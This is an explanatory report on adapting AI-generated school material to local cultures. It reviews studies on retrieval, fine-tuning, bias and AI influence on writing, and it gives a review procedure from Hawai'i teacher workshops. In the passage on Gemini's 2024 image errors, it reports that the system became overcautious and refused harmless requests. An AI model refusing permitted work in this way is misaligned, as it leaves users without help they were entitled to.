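Nine teachers and three specialists used both AdaPT and ChatGPT to adapt a real information technology lesson for a weaker class like ones they had taught. They then rated AdaPT on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant "no better than ChatGPT." Average ratings ranged from 5.33 for the balance of basic and advanced tasks to 6.83 for completeness. In a pilot, two teachers using AdaPT adapted plans in 15 to 20 minutes, while colleagues without it typically took over an hour.

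These ratings are favorable, but the teachers knew which tool they were judging, and nobody measured what students learned. The teachers rated whether the plan was clear, workable and suited to the class, but were not directly asked whether the local details were true. They also noticed that the model was poor at telling easy tasks from hard ones, which fits the lowest score.

Some of AdaPT's advantage may come from the class description rather than the software. When the same teachers used ChatGPT, they often just asked for easier or harder tasks without first describing the class, though anyone can do that in an ordinary chatbot.

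One teacher entered only the region, and AdaPT inferred the adjustments from it. This is convenient, but the inference is the same kind of guess as giving every student in Kerala a problem about an uncle in Dubai. Rural students may be more interested in football or phones than in crops, and a teacher can find out by asking them.

### Giving the model local sources

Retrieval works well for the curriculum standards that AdaPT looks up, because there is one official text and it is either in the collection or not. Customs are much harder to retrieve. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) compared looking them up in a collection that the researchers had assembled from four cultural datasets with looking them up through Google search.

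Search worked well on quiz questions. On questions about Ethiopia, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 60.3 percent alone, 62.9 percent with the best version of the collection and 74.2 percent with search. When asked for the most popular sports team in Ethiopia, the model alone chose Real Madrid. With search, it chose "coffee," short for the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club.

The collection was less useful because it had gaps and the software often retrieved the wrong passages. A passage might be about the right country but a different situation, or the right situation in a different country, and either could mislead the model. Having the model discard irrelevant passages first helped a little.

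For stories, neither method made a measurable difference. The researchers had Gemini write stories set in ten countries, and nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were. The average ratings were about the same with the collection, with search and with no sources. A Mexican story written with sources named more dishes and games than one without, but such details alone don't make a story sound as if someone from Mexico wrote it. Search also sometimes led Gemini to summarize the topic instead of telling a story, which lowered its ratings.

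In another test, Gemini had to guess the nationality of "a fighter" from four options, and the only right answer was that it couldn't tell. It picked the stereotyped nationality considerably more often with search than without. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) found that stereotyped documents can increase bias even on subjects they don't cover. GPT-3.5's bias score on ambiguous questions about nationality rose from 17.75 to 24.09 when it retrieved stereotyped documents that didn't cover nationality.

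All these models are old and most are small, but search also gave mixed results with newer models, in the tests by Chen and colleagues and on the cultural riddles.

Teachers will usually get better material by choosing the source documents themselves than by letting the model search for them. For a unit on a local strike, these might be the curriculum page, two letters from the town archive and the union's own account, each labeled with its author and date. Someone should check the documents first, because a model rarely rejects a false description of a custom when it is attributed to a respectable source. The prompt should also tell the model to flag any question the documents don't answer, rather than answer it from its training data.

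### Training on local texts and answers

Further training changes the model itself, so it can address problems that a prompt can't, such as weak grammar in a language with little digital text. Developers may continue pretraining on local texts, or train the model on sample questions and answers. A publisher would normally need technical help and an open model to do either.

Training can fix one problem and worsen another. Arif and colleagues trained three open models on good advice for 67 countries, with only the country named in each request. They then trained another version that also saw requests containing true and false customs, and learned to correct the false ones. The table shows how often Llama's advice matched the documented custom, in percent:

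| Version of Llama | Only the country named | True custom added | False custom added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.6 | 93.3 | 17.3 |
| Trained with the country only | 70.4 | 99.6 | 5.7 |
| Also trained to correct false customs | 70.1 | 86.9 | 85.4 |

The first kind of training improved the advice but made the model even more likely to accept a false claim. The second kind fixed that but made the model somewhat less likely to accept true claims. In a classroom, a chatbot trained the second way could tell a girl she is wrong about how her own family celebrates, a risk the researchers also point out.

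Much of the improvement probably came from Llama learning a better way to answer questions about customs in general, rather than learning new facts about particular countries. On eight countries that were left out of the training, and whose customs it therefore can't have learned from it, Llama improved from 60.2 to 67.0 percent. That was more than half its gain on the countries it had trained on.

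*Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that training also has to fit the task, since a model trained on a values questionnaire won't necessarily recognize an insult in Turkish. Its system, CultureManager, starts from a few examples of the task, searches the web for related cultural material, and uses GPT-4o to turn that material into about 1,000 training examples per culture. Each culture gets its own adapter, a small add-on that leaves the main model unchanged. The model itself acts as a router. It is asked which culture a new text belongs to, and its answer determines which adapter is used, if any.

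The researchers tested it mostly on detecting things like hate speech, stereotypes and spam. These are average F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B on two such tasks in each language, where 100 is perfect:

| Language | Unchanged model | Cultural prompt | Trained on a values survey | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0 | 56.3 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Bengali | 48.2 | 49.3 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| Chinese | 30.0 | 27.6 | 23.0 | 49.6 |
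| Spanish | 48.4 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 54.7 |
| Turkish | 44.1 | 57.4 | 52.6 | 61.7 |

In Arabic, a long cultural prompt did almost as well as the training, for a tiny fraction of the work. But prompting was unreliable. When a different small model answered true-or-false questions about five countries, the same kind of prompt lowered its scores for four of them, including a drop from 47.8 to 27.8 for Türkiye. CultureManager raised the scores for all five countries.

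Training on one culture at a time seems to help, because the right answer in one place can be wrong in another. A single model trained on the survey answers of all five cultures together averaged 44.5 in Turkish and 37.6 in Arabic, compared with 52.6 and 43.0 for training on one culture at a time. With an expanded version of the survey data, however, the mixed training did better in Arabic.

Nobody checked the training examples that GPT-4o wrote. One is the statement that in German companies "rules and regulations are strictly followed," labeled as true. A publisher that used the same method for school stories could train its model on clichés about the countries it wanted to portray accurately, so local readers should check a good sample of the examples before training starts. The tests involved sorting short texts, so they don't show that the method would improve a story or a lesson.

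### Is a regional model worth using?

The tests by Zhang and colleagues in *The Masked Advantage* and by Choi and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that specializing a model in a local language isn't enough to make it reliable on the local culture.

Several governments and companies promote "sovereign" models as better guides to their own societies. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) tested models on customs in six countries, and GPT-4o did as well as or better than the sovereign models. A country may still want its own model for reasons such as privacy or independence from foreign companies.

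No single global model is best for every language. In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy over 91 languages, but another model beat it in 36 of them. Some of those leads may be too small to matter, but a publisher should still check the scores for its own language.

### When a correction goes too far

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot drew racially diverse people when users asked for Nazi-era German soldiers, and added people who weren't white to pictures of America's Founding Fathers, according to MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024). Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people while it worked on a fix.

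*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Google's explanation of its image generator's errors, is useful to anyone writing instructions for a model. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, so that a request for "football players" wouldn't always produce one ethnicity. That was a reasonable answer to underrepresentation, but it didn't account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

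A text model can make the same mistake less visibly. If a publisher gives the model a standing instruction to "always include diverse characters," it may put Black and white children in the same classroom in a story set in an Alabama school in 1950. The story would look inclusive but hide the segregation that the lesson should explain.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested whether models can identify when to treat groups differently. They wrote 16,000 questions in eight sets, four about facts and four about values. The groups should get different answers in half the questions and the same answer in the other half. One question is about what a clothing shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear. The right answer is a baseball cap but not a hijab, because American law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religion.

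Two scores summarize the results:

difference awareness = correct answers where groups differ ÷ all questions where groups differ

contextual awareness = correct answers where groups differ ÷ (those correct answers + questions where the model wrongly treats groups differently)

A model needs to do well on both measures, because one that always said the groups differed, and always picked the right group when they did, would score a perfect 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness. Random guessing gives one-third on each.

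GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness tests, which mostly reward treating everyone alike, but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new questions. Telling models to be unbiased reduced their difference awareness in nearly every case. One model had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after the instruction it said that neither sex was. When told to pay more attention to differences, models identified more real differences but also reported more that did not exist.

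A two-step request may work better than either instruction. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models first decide whether group membership should matter in the situation, and only then answer. This gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. The researchers think models can often recognize when group membership matters but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. However, even when the researchers supplied the right answer to the first step, the final decision sometimes failed to improve or got worse.

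Their tests also used only the questions about values, some of which are politically disputed. One question is whether there should be an effort to raise the share of Black Americans among college teachers, and the test counts "yes" as correct. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark it differently, and Wang and colleagues say that users may reasonably choose other values. The 28 wins therefore partly measure agreement with the test's writers. The factual questions are a better guide for schools, because lessons on conscription or religious dress have to be accurate about the differences whatever the teacher's politics.

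A publisher can test a new standing instruction on requests that leave the characters open, such as a story about a science club today, and on requests with a fixed cast, such as the signing of the US Constitution. The editor runs each request 20 times with the instruction and 20 times without it. If the science club becomes more varied and the signers stay white, the instruction works. If the signers become more varied too, the instruction needs an exception for real people and historical settings.

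## Deciding which errors matter to students and who approves the material

An editor without time to fix every marked passage would naturally start with the errors that harm students most. Researchers have measured some effects of this kind, but for whole courses or for adult readers and writers, not for single errors in a worksheet.

### A year of ethnic studies in San Francisco

Ethnic studies courses teach the histories of groups that ordinary courses often leave out. In San Francisco's pilot course, ninth graders studied the genocide of Native Americans in California and labor organizing by African Americans and Filipino Americans, and did projects in their own communities. Three high schools automatically placed students in the course if their eighth-grade grades were below a C average (2.0).

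Bonilla, Dee and Penner (2021) used that rule in *Ethnic studies increases longer-run academic engagement and attainment* to compare students just below the cutoff with otherwise similar students just above it. In a sample of 1,405 students, falling below the cutoff raised the high school graduation rate by 16 to 19 percentage points.

This effect is so large that it's hard to take at face value. Some students below the cutoff didn't take the course and some above it did, so the rule raised the chance of taking it by only 27 percentage points. If the whole gain came from taking the course, then the course raised the chance of graduating by roughly 58 to 69 points (15.7 ÷ 0.27 to 18.5 ÷ 0.27) for students who took it because of the rule. Only about 117 students were below the cutoff, and four teachers taught the course. The true effect could be much smaller and still be worthwhile.

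A Hoover Institution commentary reports a different objection from two professors, Sander and Wyner. They point out that grades fell the following year on both sides of the cutoff, but fell less among students below it. That isn't a strong objection, since a smaller fall than similar students had is still a benefit. The commentary also mentions the small number of students, which is a better reason for doubt.

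In *Cultural Relevance at Scale*, Bisht, Bonilla and colleagues (2026) studied the course after it spread across the district. They followed ten cohorts from grade 6 to grade 12 and compared students' grades before and after they took it. Grade averages rose by 0.17 points, or 0.24 standard deviations, and the course failure rate fell by 5.6 percentage points. The first study of the pilot, *The Causal Effects of Cultural Relevance*, found a gain of 1.4 grade points, about eight times as large. The results differ partly because the pilot result applies to struggling students, who also gained more than others in the district study.

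The gain of 0.17 is the more believable figure, and it is large for an education program. The biggest improvements were in math and science, so generous grading in ethnic studies can't explain them. But students whose grades were about to improve anyway may have been more likely to enroll, and the researchers could only partly adjust for that.

Neither study isolates the effect of representation, because the students also got trained teachers, a year of discussion and a project in their own community. A publisher can't infer from these studies that putting a Latina scientist in a worksheet will raise grades.

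### Stereotypes and test scores

People who want stereotypes removed from school material often cite stereotype threat, the fear of being judged by a negative stereotype about one's group. In a well-known 2005 experiment, women did much worse on a math test when told it measured gender differences (d = −0.82), but the study included only 45 women.

*Registered Replication Report* describes eight repetitions of that experiment with 1,502 participants. Among the 822 women, the effect was practically zero (d = −0.006), and the margin of error rules out an effect larger than about 0.15 in either direction. *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility* found that reminding Asian women of identities linked to stereotypes about math didn't change their scores either.

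Murphy, a psychologist who has studied stereotype threat for more than 20 years, defends the idea in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*. She argues that the worry it describes is real even when scores don't fall, and she expects scores to fall only on hard tests with something at stake. She also points to an analysis in which effects on Black students seem to persist, and to a very large test of the effect with Black students that is still in progress.

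Murphy's distinction between worry and performance is fair, but accepting it means giving up the claim about performance, which publishers rely on most often. Each condition added to the theory also makes it less useful for predicting the effect of an ordinary worksheet. An editor should remove a stereotype because it is false or demeaning, without promising that removing it will raise girls' math scores.

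### How AI text changes opinions and writing

There is better evidence that AI text changes what people think, even when every statement in it is true. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues had 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led to the first ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries, and others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o.

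The readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), the average was 3.47 after the Wikipedia summaries and 3.57 after GPT-4o's ordinary ones (d = 0.14). The average was 3.67 after summaries the researchers had the model write from a liberal viewpoint and 3.36 after those from a conservative viewpoint.

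These shifts are small, and the researchers measured them right after the reading. Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline either, so the result doesn't show which summary was fairer.

AI suggestions can also change how people write about their own lives. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks off. Some wrote without AI, and others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The model's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas.

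The researchers scored how similar the Indian and American texts were in meaning. The average rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it (d = 0.44). Much of that rise could come from GPT-4o having written about half of the Indians' text and 42 percent of the Americans'. A fairer test compares writers who used AI with writers from the other country who didn't. With AI, Indians' writing moved closer to Americans' unaided writing (d = 0.22), and Americans' writing moved about half as far toward Indians' unaided writing (d = 0.12). Agarwal and colleagues don't report a test of whether those two effects differ, so the evidence that AI makes writing more alike is stronger than the evidence that it makes writing more American.

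The change was also clear in the emails, which didn't mention festivals or dishes. A simple program could tell Indian from American emails 83 percent of the time when they were written without AI, but only 60 percent when written with it. Guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time.

The examples show the cultural detail that writers can lose when they use AI. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family. Another, writing with AI, accepted the suggestion "because of the lights and sweets" and mentioned eating "traditional Indian breakfast items," a phrase a visitor might use. The researchers overstate the contrast, though. They report that firecrackers were missing from the AI-assisted essays, but the AI-assisted essay they print includes fireworks.

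The participants were adults recruited online, so the effect on children could be larger or smaller. A teacher who assigns an essay about a family celebration can avoid the problem by turning off writing suggestions for the first draft.

### What these studies don't measure

None of these studies changed one name, dish or example in a lesson and then measured what children learned. An unfamiliar setting could plausibly make a problem harder. A teacher in Hawai'i reported that standardized tests keep mentioning basements and her students ask what a basement is. A child who stops to wonder about that has less time to answer the question.

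A school can test this by writing two versions of a problem with the same numbers, one set in a basement and one in a place the children know, and giving each student one at random. About 80 students per version would be enough to detect a large difference, as in the small test for comparing models.

However, an error can matter even when it doesn't lower scores. A lesson that teaches a false account of a people has failed in its purpose, even if every student passes the quiz.

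### The workshops in Hawai'i

Hawai'i's public schools have to teach Hawaiian language and culture, and their teachers are adopting AI quickly. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four one-hour workshops in March 2025 with 22 teachers at two public elementary schools on O'ahu, one of which has a program taught in Hawaiian.

All but one of the teachers had used AI, and 15 had used it for teaching. They used Gemini (13 teachers) and ChatGPT (11) most. Fourteen teachers had made lesson plans with AI, and about 40 percent of the group had used it for work involving Hawaiian culture, such as translation. Half of the teachers had come across biased output.

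The researchers showed the teachers several real outputs. In one, about Captain James Cook's relationship with Hawai'i, ChatGPT wrote that Cook was welcomed at first, tensions grew, and "his visit ended tragically with his death in Hawai'i in 1779." The answer left out that Cook had tried to kidnap Kalani'ōpu'u, the island's ruling chief, and that his crew brought venereal diseases and tuberculosis, which killed thousands of Hawaiians. Without knowing about the attempted kidnapping, a student can't tell why anyone killed Cook. Calling his death tragic while omitting the Hawaiians' deaths suggests that his mattered more.

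From the discussions, Zhao and colleagues identified five kinds of cultural misrepresentation:

| Kind | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|
| Wrong information | ChatGPT mixed up two traditional stories about Māui, one about finding the islands and one about catching the sun |
| Surface-level culture | A math problem for Honolulu is about picking pineapples, a crop tied to the islands' colonization |
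| Western narratives | An account of the American takeover leaves out Queen Lili'uokalani's view |
| Too little diversity | Every child in a picture of a classroom looks Polynesian, though many students at the school are white |
| Culture as history | A traditional way of fishing, the hukilau, first appears as an old-fashioned line drawing |

Correcting one of the third and fourth kinds of error can introduce the other. Adding Hawaiian faces and voices corrects an omission, but showing a classroom in which everyone is Hawaiian is also wrong.

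### The tools the teachers wanted

The teachers' most distinctive proposal was a tool that would show a source's author, that author's teacher, and so on back. A link to a web page wasn't enough for them, because Hawaiian stories and proverbs have several legitimate versions, and a reader judges a version partly by who taught the person telling it. One teacher explained, "You're always going back to who was their teacher."

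Such a tool would be hard to build. Chatbots can't reliably show where a sentence came from, many of the sources aren't online, and somebody would have to record who taught whom. Even without the tool, a teacher can ask who told this version and who that person learned it from. If nobody can answer, the class can use a version with a known teller.

Other teachers wanted a display showing which viewpoints an answer includes and which it omits. A program can look for a viewpoint that the user names, but it can't list every viewpoint that a text omits. Zhao and colleagues also warn that such a display could make a suppressed fact look like one opinion among several. For example, it could label Cook's attempt to kidnap the chief a "Hawaiian perspective" when it is a fact.

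The third proposal was to mark doubtful passages with a bright warning, and students could also add these warnings. The researchers combined some of these ideas into a design for a browser add-on. Teachers would report problems, less experienced colleagues could look up earlier reports, and people with more cultural knowledge would check uncertain cases. It is only a design, so the workshops can't show whether it would catch more errors.

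### Why one teacher isn't enough

The teachers didn't all notice the same errors. Most found the pineapple problem offensive, but some in the second workshop saw no bias in it. Teachers in that workshop also hadn't heard of the 'ohe kāpala, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, so they couldn't have known the AI pictures of it were wrong. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop rejected the pictures at once. She expected that many teachers new to the islands would use them "without thinking twice."

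Zhao and colleagues conclude that a community should check the material and give more weight to people who know the culture well. The stamp example supports this. If a school relies on each teacher's judgment, the teachers who know a culture least will be the least likely to catch errors about it.

The five kinds of error are less reliable as a general list. Twenty-two volunteers from two elementary schools can't represent all teachers in Hawai'i, and the workshops included no students, elders or cultural practitioners. The researchers also chose the outputs the teachers discussed, including Cook, the pineapples and the classroom pictures, and three of the five kinds closely match those examples. The list is a good guide to what to look for, but it doesn't show how often each kind of error occurs.

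### Time, authority and the law

Some teachers felt that they had to double-check everything AI wrote, which uses up the time AI was supposed to save. A publisher can afford to pay other people to check. The Hawai'i teachers each received a $40 gift card for an hour. At that rate, paying two readers to each spend 15 minutes per lesson on 20 lessons would cost $400. A single teacher doesn't have that budget, so shared material should get most of the outside checking.

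Deciding who speaks for a group is harder. The workshops disagreed even about who should run the checks. One favored state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school. A publisher can't settle that, but it can choose at least two readers who differ in age or district. In the book, it can name them if they consent and state whose version of a story it used.

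These readers should have the final say on whether a practice is described properly and whether it belongs in a schoolbook. They shouldn't be able to remove well-documented public history because it is unflattering. For example, a Cherokee reader might reasonably ask a publisher to leave out a ceremony, but the lesson should still include the enslaved people whom Cherokee slaveholders took west.

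Some communities don't want certain knowledge published. Teachers in the Hawaiian-language program were afraid to put their materials online, where hostile people might misuse them. A review form should let a reader mark a passage "leave this out" without explaining why, since the explanation may reveal what the community wants to keep private.

Giving a chatbot a local document to work from sends that document to a company, so a publisher should get permission first. The publisher should also agree in writing on who keeps the readers' comments and corrections, and whether anyone may train a model on them.

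Laws can require a subject in one place and forbid it in another. Bisht and colleagues note that California made ethnic studies a graduation requirement starting with the class of 2030, though the state's latest budget didn't fund the requirement, while Arizona banned Mexican American studies in 2010. Reviewers should record legal limits separately from errors. If a law keeps a topic out of a lesson, they should note that reason in the file so that a school elsewhere knows to put the topic back.

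### A short review procedure

A reviewer first checks who is missing, using a standard chosen in advance, and marks errors by type, as the readers of the Indian stories did. The next steps are to rank the errors and decide what to do with the lesson:

1. Next to each error, write what a student would wrongly believe or be unable to do.
2. Rate the harm. It is high if the error spoils the point of the lesson, demeans a group or gives some students worse teaching.
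3. Estimate the reach, meaning how many students will see the error and whether anyone is likely to correct it in class.
4. Write down the correction, how long it would take and who is able to make it.
5. Fix the most harmful errors first. If two are equally harmful, start with the one that reaches more students, and then with the quicker correction.

A lesson is ready to use when only minor errors remain. A lesson with serious errors should be repaired if someone available can fix them all before the class. The reviewer should reject a lesson if its main idea depends on an error, or if nobody available knows enough to check it.

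Suppose a teacher in Honolulu has a chatbot write a week of material about Hawai'i for ten-year-olds, and the material contains several of the problems from the workshops. All five fifth-grade classes will use it, so every error will reach the same students.

| Error | Harm | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The account of Cook leaves out the kidnapping and the diseases | High: it is the main reading | Add two sentences from a checked source (10 minutes) |
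| Two Māui stories are mixed together | High: students have to learn these stories | Use the version the class already has (5 minutes) |
| The pineapple problem has no whole-number answer | High: students can't solve it sensibly | Change one number (1 minute) |
| Pineapples stand for Hawai'i | Medium: offensive to some families | Change the crop and ask a local colleague (5 minutes) |
| Hawaiian words lack the 'okina, a mark for a consonant | Low in an English text, high in a Hawaiian one | Correct the spelling (10 minutes) |

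The third error is in the problem that the researchers showed the teachers, although their paper doesn't mention it. Malia picks 4 more pineapples than Leilani, Leilani picks twice as many as Kai, and together they pick 28. If Kai picks k, then k + 2k + (2k + 4) = 28, so Kai picks 4.8 pineapples. If the total were 29, the answers would be whole numbers (5, 10 and 14). A reviewer who looks only for cultural problems can easily miss a mistake like this.

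All five corrections take about half an hour, so the teacher should repair the material. The new account of Cook could say that he tried to take the ruling chief hostage, that Hawaiians killed him in the fight that followed, and that diseases from his ships killed thousands. The teachers suggested replacing pineapples with kalo (taro), but the teacher using the material should still ask someone local whether the new problem makes sense.

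If the week also included a chat with a simulated Captain Cook, the teacher should reject that part. In the workshops, a chatbot playing Cook described his voyages as feats of navigation rather than as colonization. A reviewer can't approve the conversation in advance, because every student will get a different one.

The teacher can approve a worksheet that one class will use once, after asking a colleague about anything unfamiliar. A unit for a whole district should also have the community readers' approval, and the district or publisher should remain responsible for any mistakes.

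### Having students criticize the AI's answer

A flawed answer can also be useful in class if students have something to compare it with. In Qadir and Khan (2026), *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence*, engineering students at Qatar University discussed the ethics of the internet or a topic from their own course before consulting AI. Pairs wrote questions, and groups of four or five sorted them and picked the best. The groups then asked a chatbot to summarize several perspectives on one of those questions. Each group drew a diagram of its own analysis and asked the chatbot what was missing. The activity took two 50-minute classes.

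The order matters because students who see a fluent answer first may never think of what it leaves out. One student noticed that ChatGPT's examples of internet shutdowns included Iran and Turkmenistan but not Gaza.

Half of the 140 students Qadir and Khan surveyed preferred group work with AI, 29 percent preferred AI alone and 4 percent preferred group work without AI. Nearly half said the timing of the AI consultation made a big difference. The study had no comparison group and didn't test what students learned, so it shows only that many of them liked the method.

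A fifth-grade teacher could use the original ChatGPT answer about Cook in the same way. The class first reads a short Hawaiian account and a page from a ship's journal, and groups list what a fair summary should include. The teacher then hands out the AI's answer. Students tick what it covers, write in what it leaves out, and underline words like "tragically" that favor one side. Each group then rewrites the answer in four sentences and notes which source supports each sentence.

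Ten-year-olds need more help with this than university students do. Teachers in the workshops worried that children believe whatever they read, so the teacher should tell them at the start that the answer has serious gaps. The sources should supply the missing viewpoint, so that no Hawaiian child has to speak for all Hawaiians.
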